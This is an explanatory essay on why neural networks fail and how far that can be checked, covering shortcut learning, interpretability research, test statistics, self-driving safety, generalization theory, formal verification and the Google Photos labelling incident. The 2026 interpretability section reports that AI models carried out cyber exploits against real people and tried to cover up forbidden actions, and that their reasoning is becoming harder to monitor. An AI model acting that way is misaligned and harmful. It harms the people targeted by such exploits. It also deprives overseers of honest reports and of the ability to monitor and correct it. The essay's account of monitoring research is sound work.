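### Huskies, wolves and snow

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier that told wolves from huskies by detecting snow. They picked 20 training photographs by hand so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier was a logistic regression, a single weighted sum, on the outputs of an early layer of the Inception network. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

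To test whether people would notice that the classifier relied on snow, the researchers showed ten of its answers to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight answers were correct. In the other two, the classifier had mistaken a wolf without snow for a husky and a husky in snow for a wolf. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked. They then saw the same pictures with LIME's explanations and answered the same questions again.

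| Students (of 27) who | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| trusted the classifier | 10 | 3 |
| mentioned snow or the background | 12 | 25 |

The change is large for such a small group. But the study had no comparison group that only looked at the pictures a second time, and being asked the same question twice may have encouraged doubt. Nearly half of the students had also suspected that the model relied on snow after seeing only its ten answers.

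The experiment is good evidence that explanations help people spot a fault of this kind, but it gives no evidence that image networks tend to have it. The classifier had only 20 training pictures and a perfect clue in the background, so it could hardly have learned to use anything else. Inception supplied only low-level features and did not classify the two animals.

### Horses and a copyright tag

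Nobody had planted the fault in the horse case. Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs covering 20 classes of object. (Bach has since published as Lapuschkin.) One classifier was a deep network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older method that describes many small regions of a picture with hand-designed measurements, summarises how these differ from typical ones, and feeds the summary to a linear classifier.

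To see what each classifier relied on, they used layer-wise relevance propagation. The program starts with the final score and passes it back through the model, dividing it at each step in proportion to what each input contributed:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\, R_j, \qquad z_{ij} = w_{ij} x_i$$

If a unit's share of the final score is 8, its inputs divide that 8 in proportion to what they contributed to the unit's sum. Inputs that contributed 3 and 1 to a sum of 4 get 6 and 2. At the end every pixel has a share. The shares would add up to exactly the score, but the researchers add a constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by numbers close to zero, so the total is approximate.

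The two classifiers recognised horses almost equally well, with an average precision of 80.45% for Fisher vectors and 81.60% for the deep network. In one horse picture, however, nearly all the relevance for the Fisher vector classifier lay on a photographer's copyright tag in the bottom left corner. Its average relevance over many horse pictures was also high in that corner. When the researchers removed the tag from a picture, the Fisher vector classifier's relevance map changed completely, while the deep network's map, which highlighted the horse, hardly changed.

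Boats were similar. The Fisher vector classifier mostly used the water below the boat, and the deep network mostly used the boat. To measure this across all 20 classes, Bach and colleagues took the boxes that annotators had drawn around each object and divided the average relevance per pixel outside the box by the average inside it:

$$\mu = \frac{\frac{1}{|P_{\text{out}}|}\sum_{q \in P_{\text{out}}} R_q}{\frac{1}{|P_{\text{in}}|}\sum_{p \in P_{\text{in}}} R_p}$$

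The ratio was generally higher for Fisher vectors, so the older method depended more on surroundings. The deep network did much better on sheep (74.04% against 49.58%). It followed the animal's outline, while the Fisher vector classifier responded to the wool.

The deep network does well in this comparison, but its depth may not be the reason. It was trained first on a large general collection and then on the 2012 edition of PASCAL VOC, while the Fisher vector classifier was trained only on the 2007 edition, so the network may have encountered the tag less often. The follow-up *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) points out that the Fisher vector maps are also coarser. Its title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language.

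### Asthma and the risk of death

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large American project from the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die. Hospitals would use the predictions to admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. The most accurate models were neural networks. On one set of patients, a network had an AUC of 0.86, meaning that 86% of the time it gave a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived. Logistic regression scored 0.77, but the project nevertheless chose it for use with patients.

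The reason was a rule learned by a third method, which was less accurate but produced rules that people could read. According to the rule, patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. They would have been in much greater danger if left at home.

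The fault here differs from a copyright tag. The data supported an estimate of

$$P(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma, intensive care likely})$$

while the decision to admit a patient depends on

$$P(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma, sent home})$$

A model could perfectly estimate patients' risk of death with the usual care and still lead to deaths if a hospital used that estimate as their risk without it. No test set from the same hospitals would expose this problem, because its patients had received the same care. The logistic regression model had also learned the pattern, but the project's members could see its weight for asthma and change it.

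The claim that the neural network had learned the asthma pattern is an inference. Caruana and colleagues wrote in 2015 that it "certainly" had, and in a talk two years later Caruana (2017) said "probably". It very likely had, since the pattern was strong enough for two simpler methods to find. Anyone who suspected this could have checked easily without reading the weights, by entering the same patient with and without asthma and comparing the two predictions. Caruana and colleagues list several ways of repairing the network, such as retraining it without the asthma patients, but say the project rejected the network because nobody could tell what other patterns of this kind it contained. For example, pregnant women might also have received extra care and so appeared to be at low risk.

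Two decades later they returned to one of the project's data sets, with 14,199 patients and 46 facts about each, and used a model that adds up a separate curve for each fact and a few tables for pairs of facts:

$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

The function $g$ converts the predicted probability to a scale on which effects can be added. A doctor can look at each curve and redraw it. The model learned the asthma pattern again, and also learned that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain seemed to lower the risk, probably for the same reason. The rules of the 1990s had not included chest pain. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk summary from the scientific association AAAS, Caruana says he believes the old network had also learned this pattern without anybody knowing. If so, the project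 was right to be cautious, though again nobody tested the network.

The readable model had an AUC of 0.857 on these patients, against 0.843 for logistic regression. The neural network of the 1990s had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same data, so choosing a model that people could check sacrificed very little accuracy. This approach works when the inputs are facts such as age and blood pressure. A curve for each of the 150,528 values in a colour photograph would explain nothing, because no single value means anything on its own.

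### What remains of the argument about deep networks

The snow classifier was a weighted sum that its makers had deliberately made faulty, the copyright tag misled an older type of image classifier, and the asthma rule appeared in models that people could read. None of them is an example of a deep network relying on the wrong evidence. In the one direct comparison, the deep network relied on better evidence than the other model.

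The cases do support the more general claim that training rewards a model for using whatever predicts the label, and that the model will also score well on a test set with the same quirks. That reasoning doesn't depend on the type of model, so it applies to deep networks. The dumbbells with arms confirm it in a small way, and the 2019 experiment in which a network learned from invisible changes to pictures confirms it more strongly.

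The pneumonia case also suggests that opacity makes faults harder to find. People found the asthma rule because they could read it, and they found the chest pain pattern only when they had a more detailed readable model. With an opaque model, they could have tested any suspicion they already had, but they would have had no list of patterns to go through. This is a reason to worry about unknown faults in deep networks, though it gives no estimate of how many there are.

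### The tank story

A fourth case, more popular than the other three, is a story that the US Army trained a neural network to find camouflaged tanks in photographs. In the story, the network passed every test but failed in the field, because all the pictures with tanks were taken on cloudy days and it had learned to recognise the weather.

The essayist Gwern, in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, collected versions of the tank story going back to the early 1990s and could not trace any of them to an original report. They differ on most details, including whether the tanks were American or Soviet, which pictures were sunny, and how the mistake was discovered. In Marvin Minsky's version, the difference between the pictures came from how a laboratory had developed two rolls of film, not from the weather.

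The most likely origin of the rumour is a question from an audience. In 2013, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled that about half a century earlier he had heard a talk about a network that detected tanks, and had suggested that it was only telling bright pictures from dim ones. Gwern connects this with work by Laveen Kanal and Neal Randall in the early 1960s. They processed their aerial photographs in a way that removed overall brightness, so if theirs was the network, Fredkin's suggestion was probably wrong. Kanal and Randall published a paper on the work in 1964, but the Army then classified the project's final reports, and no further papers followed that might have countered the rumour.

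Minsky also told a better-attested story of the same kind. A friend in Italy had trained a perceptron, an early, simple neural network, to distinguish Bach's chorales from those of music students. Minsky looked through the scores and noticed that the notes in one corner of the page were enough to tell them apart, and his friend confirmed it. Gwern accepts that such flaws are real but thinks the tank story exaggerates their importance, and would prefer people to worry about systems that pursue the wrong objective. The snow classifier is already becoming a similar legend. Gwern quotes a 2017 article that presents it as an honest attempt that went wrong.

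### Whether the explanations can be trusted

An explanation of an opaque model can be false. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (June 2016), Zachary Lipton complained that researchers used the word "interpretable" for different things and rarely said which they meant. Some meant that a person could follow the model's whole calculation, while others meant that a second program could produce a plausible account of an answer afterwards. Lipton warned that these later accounts may mislead, especially if people choose among methods by how convincing the results look. He also denied that linear models are always easier to interpret than deep networks, since a weighted sum of thousands of obscure quantities is also hard to understand.

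Ribeiro and colleagues had already acknowledged part of this. A weighted sum over patches cannot explain a model that labels sepia photographs "retro", because the tint is in every patch. If the model's behaviour is strongly non-linear even for pictures close to the original, no such sum will describe it well. They proposed measuring how well the sum fits and reporting this with the explanation. Greying out patches is also a problem because it produces pictures unlike any in the training set, and a network's scores for unfamiliar pictures can be erratic.

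In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues directly tested whether saliency maps reflect what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and computed the saliency map at each stage. A map that reflects what the network has learned should change greatly as the learned weights are replaced. Plain slope maps did change. Maps from a popular variant called guided backpropagation hardly changed, and looked much like the output of a program that simply traces edges. People expect a good explanation to highlight an object's edges, so such a map can look right whatever the network has learned.

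Alexander Binder, who worked on the horse study, and others replied in 2023 that the test is less decisive than it seems. Randomising the upper layers leaves the strong responses of the lower layers in place, and those are likely to keep influencing the output. We should therefore expect some similarity between the maps even from a sound method.

Another way to check a relevance map is to damage the picture. Bach and colleagues replaced regions with random content, starting with the most relevant, and the classifier's score fell faster than when they chose regions at random. The map therefore contains some information about the model, though a map can do better than a random order and still be wrong in many places. The safest way to use an explanation is to form suspicions from it and then test them by other means. Removing the copyright tag and trying the newsgroup classifier on web pages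 were both tests of this kind.

### Interpretability in 2025 and 2026

Work on single units continued after 2016 and ran into the problem that Szegedy and colleagues had pointed to. Many units in Inception's first version responded to several unrelated things. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) attributes the difficulty to superposition, in which features share units, and applies a tool called a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's outputs $h$ as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

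$$h \approx b + \sum_k a_k d_k, \qquad \text{with most } a_k = 0$$

Each direction $d_k$ is a combination of units, as in the 2013 experiment, but it is learned in training rather than chosen at random. Some of these combinations are easier to interpret than individual units.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, traced many of the risks of AI to opacity, because people who cannot see how a model works cannot predict harmful behaviour or rule it out. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in one of its mid-sized language models, though Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more. Researchers could also follow some calculations step by step. When the model named the capital of the state containing Dallas, a feature for Dallas activated one for Texas, which helped to activate one for Austin. Amodei expected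 a reliable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, and set Anthropic the goal of being able to detect most problems in models by 2027.

Researchers soon began to doubt sparse autoencoders themselves. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026) recounts that different teams got different lists of features from the same model. A feature that seemed to mean "God" might also respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text, or to unrelated text. Features generally did no better than simpler methods at practical tasks such as lie detection. Sparse autoencoders also had trouble with a check much like that of Adebayo and colleagues, because common summary scores could not reliably distinguish a trained network's features from those of a network with random weights. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic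 Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress directly.

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, argued that single units had been interpretable all along. One Inception unit that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars had long been taken as proof that networks mix unrelated concepts. Cammarata noticed that both have a V-shaped outline, and that the unit also responds to foxes and V-shaped flames. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026), in 2023 he could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 units in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. With modern AI tools, he judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 had one main meaning. His preliminary estimate for a much newer model, Qwen3-32B, was about 90%, counting a unit's positive and negative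 responses separately.

With 500 units, the sampling error on 70% is only about two percentage points. The main uncertainty is what counts as one meaning. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata defines it too loosely. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything* (2026), calls the work important but warns against reading the figures as a jump from 1.7% to 90%, since they are not comparable. The 2013 experiment suggests a useful control, which is to test random mixtures of units. If these also had one main meaning 70% of the time, the figure would reflect how people and programs name units rather than a property of the units themselves. Nanda also doubts that understanding most units separately would be enough, because a harmful plan could arise from a combination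 of units that each look harmless.

Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain networks completely. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote on 3 December that the team now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that reading a model's written reasoning is becoming a less dependable way to monitor it. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its steps, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. Another reason is that models have done real harm or tried to. In 2025, Amodei wrote that there was no solid real-world evidence of models deceiving people or seeking power. Lindsey's update cited cyber exploits against real people and systems and attempts to cover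 up forbidden actions, and investigators wanted to know what had led to them.

The newer tools translate a model's internal activity into ordinary sentences. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* introduced one in May 2026, partly because the output of sparse autoencoders was itself hard to read. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) use layer-wise relevance propagation, the older method from the horse study, to improve a tool for reading out the concepts in a model's middle layers. Lindsey considers it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly.

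## What theory and formal checking could promise

Researchers who do not understand how a network works internally can still try to prove something about its behaviour. One statistical guarantee, which underlies every published error rate, requires no access to the network's weights.

### What a test score guarantees

Let $L$ be the probability that a classifier gets a new image wrong, and $\hat{L}$ its error rate on $n$ test images. If all the images are independent draws from the same distribution, an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 limits how far apart the two are likely to be:

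$$P\bigl(|\hat{L} - L| \ge \epsilon\bigr) \le 2e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$$

For ImageNet's 150,000 test images, the right-hand side is 5% when $\epsilon$ is 0.0035, so we can be 95% confident that the true error rate is within 0.35 percentage points of the measured error rate. A developer who tries many networks on the same test images and keeps the best needs a wider margin, because the best result may be partly due to luck. The right-hand side is $k$ times as large for $k$ networks, but the 95% margin grows to only 0.59 points for 1,000 networks.

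The guarantee covers the average error over one distribution. If one picture in a thousand is of a certain kind, a network that always fails on that kind loses only a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy. On inputs from any other distribution, the guarantee allows an error rate of up to 100%. It is therefore compatible with the measured drops in accuracy on noisy and accented speech, and with adversarial examples, which hardly ever occur in the distribution the test images come from.

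### Failures too rare for a test to catch

A test without a single failure does not show that the failure rate is zero. If a system fails with probability $F$ on each independent trial, it gets through $n$ trials without failing with probability $(1-F)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $F$ at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-F)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad F \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

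A classifier that labels all 10,000 images in a test set correctly could still have an error rate of 0.03%. At that rate, it would make a mistake about every two minutes if it processed 30 images a second from a camera.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they do no worse, which would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, running day and night at 25 miles an hour. By the time of the report, Google's cars had driven themselves for about 1.3 million miles with no deaths. By the $3/n$ rule, this ruled out only death rates above roughly 230 per 100 million miles, more than 200 times the human rate.

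Even a good car would probably fail this test. A car exactly as safe as the average driver would have three deaths on average over 275 million miles, so it would have only a 5% chance of having none. A car twice as safe would have a 22% chance. A realistic test has to allow for some deaths, which makes it much longer. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet with a true death rate 20% below the human one would have to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference, which would take the same 100 cars some 500 years. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the same comparison would take 161 million miles. They concluded that test-driving alone could not establish safety before the cars went on sale.

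Ten years later, Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, has nearly covered that distance. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. Its figures imply about three crashes with a serious injury or a death, compared with about 58 that it estimates human drivers would have had. Waymo calculated that benchmark itself, but outside research offers some support. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026) reports that researchers for American car insurers found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile over 50 million of the company's earlier miles.

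Clubic notes that deaths are still too rare for Waymo to give a separate rate, but at least one occurred during those miles. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026) describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and was killed by another car. The Waymo car may well have done nothing wrong, but the human rate of 1.09 also includes deaths regardless of fault. Counting one death raises the upper bound from $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$, and the distance needed from 275 million miles to about 435 million.

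The calculation also assumes that the software and the mix of roads stay the same. Waymo's comparison covers surface streets in five metropolitan areas. In May 2026 the company paused its freeway service to fix how its cars operated around freeway construction sites, which more miles on surface streets would not have tested.

### Why classical theory expected large networks to fail

A test score measures how well a network generalises but gives no reason for it. Classical learning theory tried to work out in advance which kinds of model would do as well on new data as on their training data. It starts from the same calculation as for a developer choosing among $k$ networks, except that training chooses among all the possible settings of the weights. If $k$ is the number of settings and $\delta$ the accepted risk of being wrong, the margin is

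$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln k + \ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

AlexNet's 60 million weights, at 32 bits each, have $2^{1.92\ \text{billion}}$ possible settings. With 1.2 million training images, the margin is about 23.5, which guarantees nothing because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

Counting settings is crude because many of them give the same answers. The theory therefore uses capacity, which for a task with two classes is the largest number of examples that a type of model can label in every possible way. A straight line can split three points on a sheet of paper in every way, provided they are not in a row, but it cannot do this for four points, however they are arranged. The curves $\sin(\alpha x)$ have only one adjustable value, $\alpha$, but infinite capacity, so capacity is not simply the number of adjustable values. For neural networks, however, the two are related, since capacity depends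 on the number of weights.

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that a guarantee of this kind that holds for every possible distribution exists only if capacity is finite, and is stronger when capacity is lower. This supported a common intuition among statisticians that a model with far more weights than examples would fit chance patterns in its training set and do badly on new data. Yet AlexNet had fifty weights for every training image and won the 2012 competition by a wide margin.

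There were two obvious ways to reconcile this with the theory. Gradient descent might reach only a small part of the possible settings, so that the network's effective capacity was low. Or regularisation might be responsible, meaning measures that limit overfitting, such as training on shifted copies of the images or penalising large weights.

### Networks that memorised random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested both explanations in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, which appeared in November 2016, five months after *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They replaced every training label in standard image collections with a random one and trained the usual networks with unchanged settings. The random labels had no relation to the images, so a network of low effective capacity should have failed to fit them.

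The networks fitted them almost perfectly. The table gives the percentage of images for which each network's answer matched the label, with all the regularisation measures under study switched off.

| Network and collection | Labels | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | true | 100.0 | 85.75 |
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | random | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | true | 100.0 | 76.07 |
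| Small AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | random | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Inception v3, ImageNet | true | 99.53 | 59.80 |
| Inception v3, ImageNet | random | 95.20 | 0.11 |

After training on random labels, the networks did no better than guessing on the test sets, scoring 10% on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on ImageNet. Training took only slightly longer than with true labels. The networks even fit labels attached to images of pure noise, and began to do so sooner than with photographs, perhaps because noise images differ more from one another.

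For the small Inception network, the gap between training and test accuracy was 14 points with true labels and 90 points with random ones. The design, number of weights and training method were the same in both cases, so neither capacity nor any other measure that ignores the labels can explain the difference on its own. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a network with two layers and $2n + d$ weights can fit any labels for $n$ examples with $d$ input values each. For CIFAR-10 that is about 102,000 weights, compared with 1.6 million in the small Inception network.

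Regularisation helped but wasn't essential. Inception v3 classified 77.84% of ImageNet's test images correctly with all the regularisation measures on, and 59.80% with them off, which is still about 600 times better than guessing. Regularisation didn't reliably prevent memorising either. Inception v3 still fitted 91% of the random labels with two of the measures on, but the small AlexNet failed to fit random labels when the researchers penalised large weights.

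The experiment shows that networks can memorise a training set, but not that they do so when the labels make sense. When the researchers randomised only some of the labels, test accuracy declined gradually as the share of random labels grew. The networks had evidently learned the real pattern from the remaining labels while memorising the false ones. The guarantee from a test set still holds, because testing immediately exposed the networks that had only memorised. But the result does mean that in 2016 nobody could explain why a network should work on new images from its design and perfect training score alone.

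### Explanations offered since

Zhang and colleagues suggested looking at which of the many perfect fits gradient descent selects. For a model that is a single weighted sum, they showed that gradient descent starting from zero ends at the perfect fit with the smallest weights, as measured by the square root of the sum of their squares. A related method, with no deep network or regularisation, fitted every MNIST training label and misread only 1.2% of the test digits, so the puzzle extends beyond deep networks. But small weights were a poor guide to accuracy. When the researchers first passed the digits through a standard image filter, the size of the weights rose from 220 to 390 while the error rate halved.

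In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues described a pattern called double descent. As a model grows, its test error first falls and then rises, as classical theory predicts. The error peaks around the size at which the model can only just fit all its training data, then falls again, sometimes below its earlier minimum. This description is useful, but it doesn't explain why large models behave this way.

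Many researchers now answer that training favours simple solutions among those that fit, and that simple solutions generalise. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that this changes the meaning of "simple". The classical theorems concern a simple class of models, meaning one with low capacity, and they hold whatever the world is like. The newer accounts concern the simplicity of a single trained model, which no theorem connects with accuracy on new data. Whether a model counts as simple also depends on how it is described, since a rule that is short in one notation can be long in another. The newer accounts must therefore also assume that the problems people give to networks have solutions that are simple in the same sense. That may be true of photographs, and it would explain a lot, but it needs evidence.

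A complete answer would still not cover distributional shift. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that the whole debate rests on the assumption that new data come from the same distribution as the training data.

### A limit on how far AlexNet can amplify a change

A different kind of proof uses the weights themselves. In their 2013 paper on adversarial examples, Szegedy and colleagues calculated for each layer of AlexNet the most by which it could enlarge a change in its input. If $\phi_k$ is the calculation in layer $k$, the limit $L_k$ satisfies

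$$\|\phi_k(x) - \phi_k(x+r)\| \le L_k \|r\|$$

for every input $x$ and every change $r$. The layer's biases cancel in the difference, and $\max(0,x)$ never moves two numbers further apart. So $L_k$ is at most the largest factor by which the layer's weights can stretch any input, which a computer can calculate exactly.

For the five convolutional layers they got 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11, and for the other three 3.12, 4 and 4. A change passes through all the layers in turn, so the limits multiply:

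$$2.75 \times 10 \times 7 \times 7.5 \times 11 \times 3.12 \times 4 \times 4 \approx 793{,}000$$

This leaves out AlexNet's normalisation steps, which have limits of their own.

A small product would have guaranteed that small changes to an image could not reverse the network's answer. Suppose the sum for the right class is 10 higher than the next one (an illustrative figure). A change $r$ to the image can alter the difference between two sums by at most $\sqrt{2}\,L\|r\|$, where $L$ is the product, so no change shorter than $10/(\sqrt{2}\,L)$ can reverse the answer. With $L = 793{,}000$, that length is about 0.000009. The smallest change that an ordinary image file can record, one brightness level in one colour of one pixel, is 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is over 400 times larger than any change the guarantee covers, so the guarantee is worthless in practice. The changes that misled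 AlexNet had a typical length of about 2.5. Ruling those out would require a product below 2.8, and the first layer alone has a limit of 2.75.

A large product does not show that small changes to the input can greatly change the output, because the network reaches that bound only if every layer stretches the same change as much as it can. Suppose one layer doubles horizontal changes and halves vertical ones, and the next layer does the opposite. Each has a limit of 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave every change as it was. Szegedy and colleagues stated that large limits do not imply adversarial examples. They suggested adding a penalty on the limits to the training loss, which would at least push networks towards values of $L$ small enough for the guarantee to be useful.

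### Checking every case with a solver

Formal verification avoids this looseness by working through the network's actual calculation. Engineers had long used it on computer chips and critical software. In October 2016 Xiaowei Huang and colleagues at Oxford adapted it to image classifiers, with a method that searched exhaustively through a chosen set of small alterations to an image. If the search found no misclassification, then no alteration in that set could cause one.

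A few months later, in *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues described a solver that needs no such list. The user specifies a range of inputs and a property that the outputs should have. The solver then either finds a counterexample, meaning an input in that range whose output violates the property, or proves that none exists.

A network consists of weighted sums and the function $\max(0,x)$. Standard methods for linear equations and inequalities handle the sums easily, but each unit that applies $\max(0,x)$ adds two cases, one for a positive sum and one for a negative sum. In the worst case a program has to consider every combination of cases, and *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) describes how the number of combinations grows exponentially. With 300 units there are $2^{300}$ combinations, or about $10^{90}$. The solver delays splitting a unit into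 its two cases for as long as it can, and often never has to.

Katz and colleagues tried it on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to avoid collisions. The system uses 45 small networks, each with 300 such units and about 13,000 weights. Each network was ten times larger than any that earlier methods could analyse, but AlexNet has more than 4,000 times as many weights.

### No formula for a pedestrian

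ACAS Xu also suited the method because its networks take five numbers as input, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both. An engineer can use those numbers to define each condition in a rule such as "if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, never advise that the way is clear".

The corresponding rule for a car's camera would begin "for every image that contains a pedestrian", and nobody can write that condition as a formula in pixel values. If somebody could, the formula would be a perfect pedestrian detector, and there would be no reason to train a network. Faster solvers don't help, because the difficulty is in stating what to prove.

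Researchers therefore usually prove something weaker. They take a photograph $x$ that a person has labelled and check that the network's answer $f$ stays the same for all images close to it:

$$\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon \;\Rightarrow\; f(x') = f(x)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the most by which any single pixel value may change. The proof rules out adversarial examples within that limit around that photograph. It does not cover a pedestrian in another photograph, or the same pedestrian after a step to the left, which changes many pixels by more than $\epsilon$. Researchers can report the share of test photographs for which the proof succeeds, but that share, like any test score, applies to new photographs only if they come from the same distribution as the test photographs.

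Some researchers have recently tried to describe the images indirectly. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) includes a task in which one network generates a picture of a vehicle ahead from five numbers, including the distance to it, and another estimates that distance from the picture. The solver treats the two as a single network with five inputs, so an engineer can require the estimate to match the distance. But the proof covers only pictures that the generator can produce, and people still have to test whether those resemble what a real camera records.

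### Verification of networks in 2026

The competition shows how much the tools have improved. The winning program, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up settled 3,108. Two people built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

The best programs first calculate limits on each unit's output instead of going through the cases one by one. Suppose a pixel value may lie anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, and a later unit subtracts one copy of it from another. The result is always 0, but a program that tracks only the range of each number gets −0.2 to 0.2. The best programs also track how each quantity depends on the input, so the two copies cancel. If the limits are still too loose, these programs split a unit into its two cases and calculate tighter limits for each.

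The 94% success rate overstates what the tools can do with networks in general, because the people who proposed the problems often adapted them to the tools. The vision transformers in the competition have 68,000 to 76,000 weights, about a thousandth as many as the standard ViT-B/16, and classify only about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The largest network, an image classifier from the VGG family, has 138 million weights but appears in only 18 problems. In a set of problems about indoor robots, the camera moves by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre.

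Proofs also tend to require networks trained to make them possible, and these networks are less accurate. Attacks give an upper limit on robust accuracy, while proofs give a lower limit, called certified accuracy. Kaulen trained six networks with methods he describes as state of the art and ran the winning program on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The results for four of them follow, in per cent (TinyImageNet is a collection of small photographs).

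| Collection and permitted change | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2 levels out of 255 | 83.54 | 66.04 | 6.58 |
| CIFAR-10, 2 levels, wider network | 85.37 | 60.28 | 14.33 |
| CIFAR-10, 8 levels | 57.19 | 35.49 | 1.34 |
| TinyImageNet, 1 level | 41.21 | 27.81 | 2.36 |

An ordinary CIFAR-10 network classifies about 95% of unaltered images correctly, so a guarantee against changes of 8 levels lowers accuracy by almost 40 points and still covers only a third of the images. The wider network in the second row has lower certified accuracy than the narrower one, but it may be just as robust, because the program ran out of time on one image in seven.

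The verifiers can be wrong too. The organisers counted 94 results from the fourth-placed tool, and one from the winner, as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. Many of the proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers when they run a network, so an input very close to the boundary between two answers can get a different answer in practice from the one proved. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check, and they still call verifying neural networks an open problem. Progress has been much faster on ordinary software, where an engineer can state exactly what a program must never do with its memory. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries.

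## Failures reported from products in use

Users give a product inputs that no test set or proof has covered, and sometimes publish the results. In 2015 the photo services of Google and Yahoo labelled pictures of people as apes. In May 2016 a driver died in a Tesla that was steering itself.

### Google Photos and the label "gorillas"

Google released Photos as a separate app in May 2015. It grouped people's pictures by what they showed. On 28 June, Jacky Alciné, a 22-year-old web developer in New York, looked through his own. WNYC's *Why Google 'Thought' This Black Woman Was a Gorilla* (2015) recounts that the app had correctly grouped the pictures of his brother's graduation but had labelled a series of photos of him and a friend at a concert "gorilla". Alciné explained that racists have long used such words as slurs against Black people.

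He complained on Twitter, and Yonatan Zunger, a Google executive, replied. Google had a first, incomplete fix ready within 14 hours. In tweets reproduced in Business Insider's *A major flaw in Google's algorithm allegedly tagged two black people's faces*, Zunger wrote that the app should no longer group pictures under that label. Searches could still return photos in which the software had failed to detect a face. Google had apparently used its face detector as a safeguard, suppressing the label wherever it found a face. Such a safeguard will tend to fail on the same pictures as the labelling network, since a dim or blurred photo is hard for both.

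Google told reporters that it was "appalled and genuinely sorry", according to the BBC's *Google apologises for Photos app's racist blunder*. Zunger promised longer-term work on words that need care when labelling photos of people, and on recognising dark-skinned faces. In January 2018, Wired and The Star's *Google fixed ‘racist algorithm’ by blocking gorillas from image recognition* reported that Google had instead blocked the label "gorilla", even for pictures of gorillas.

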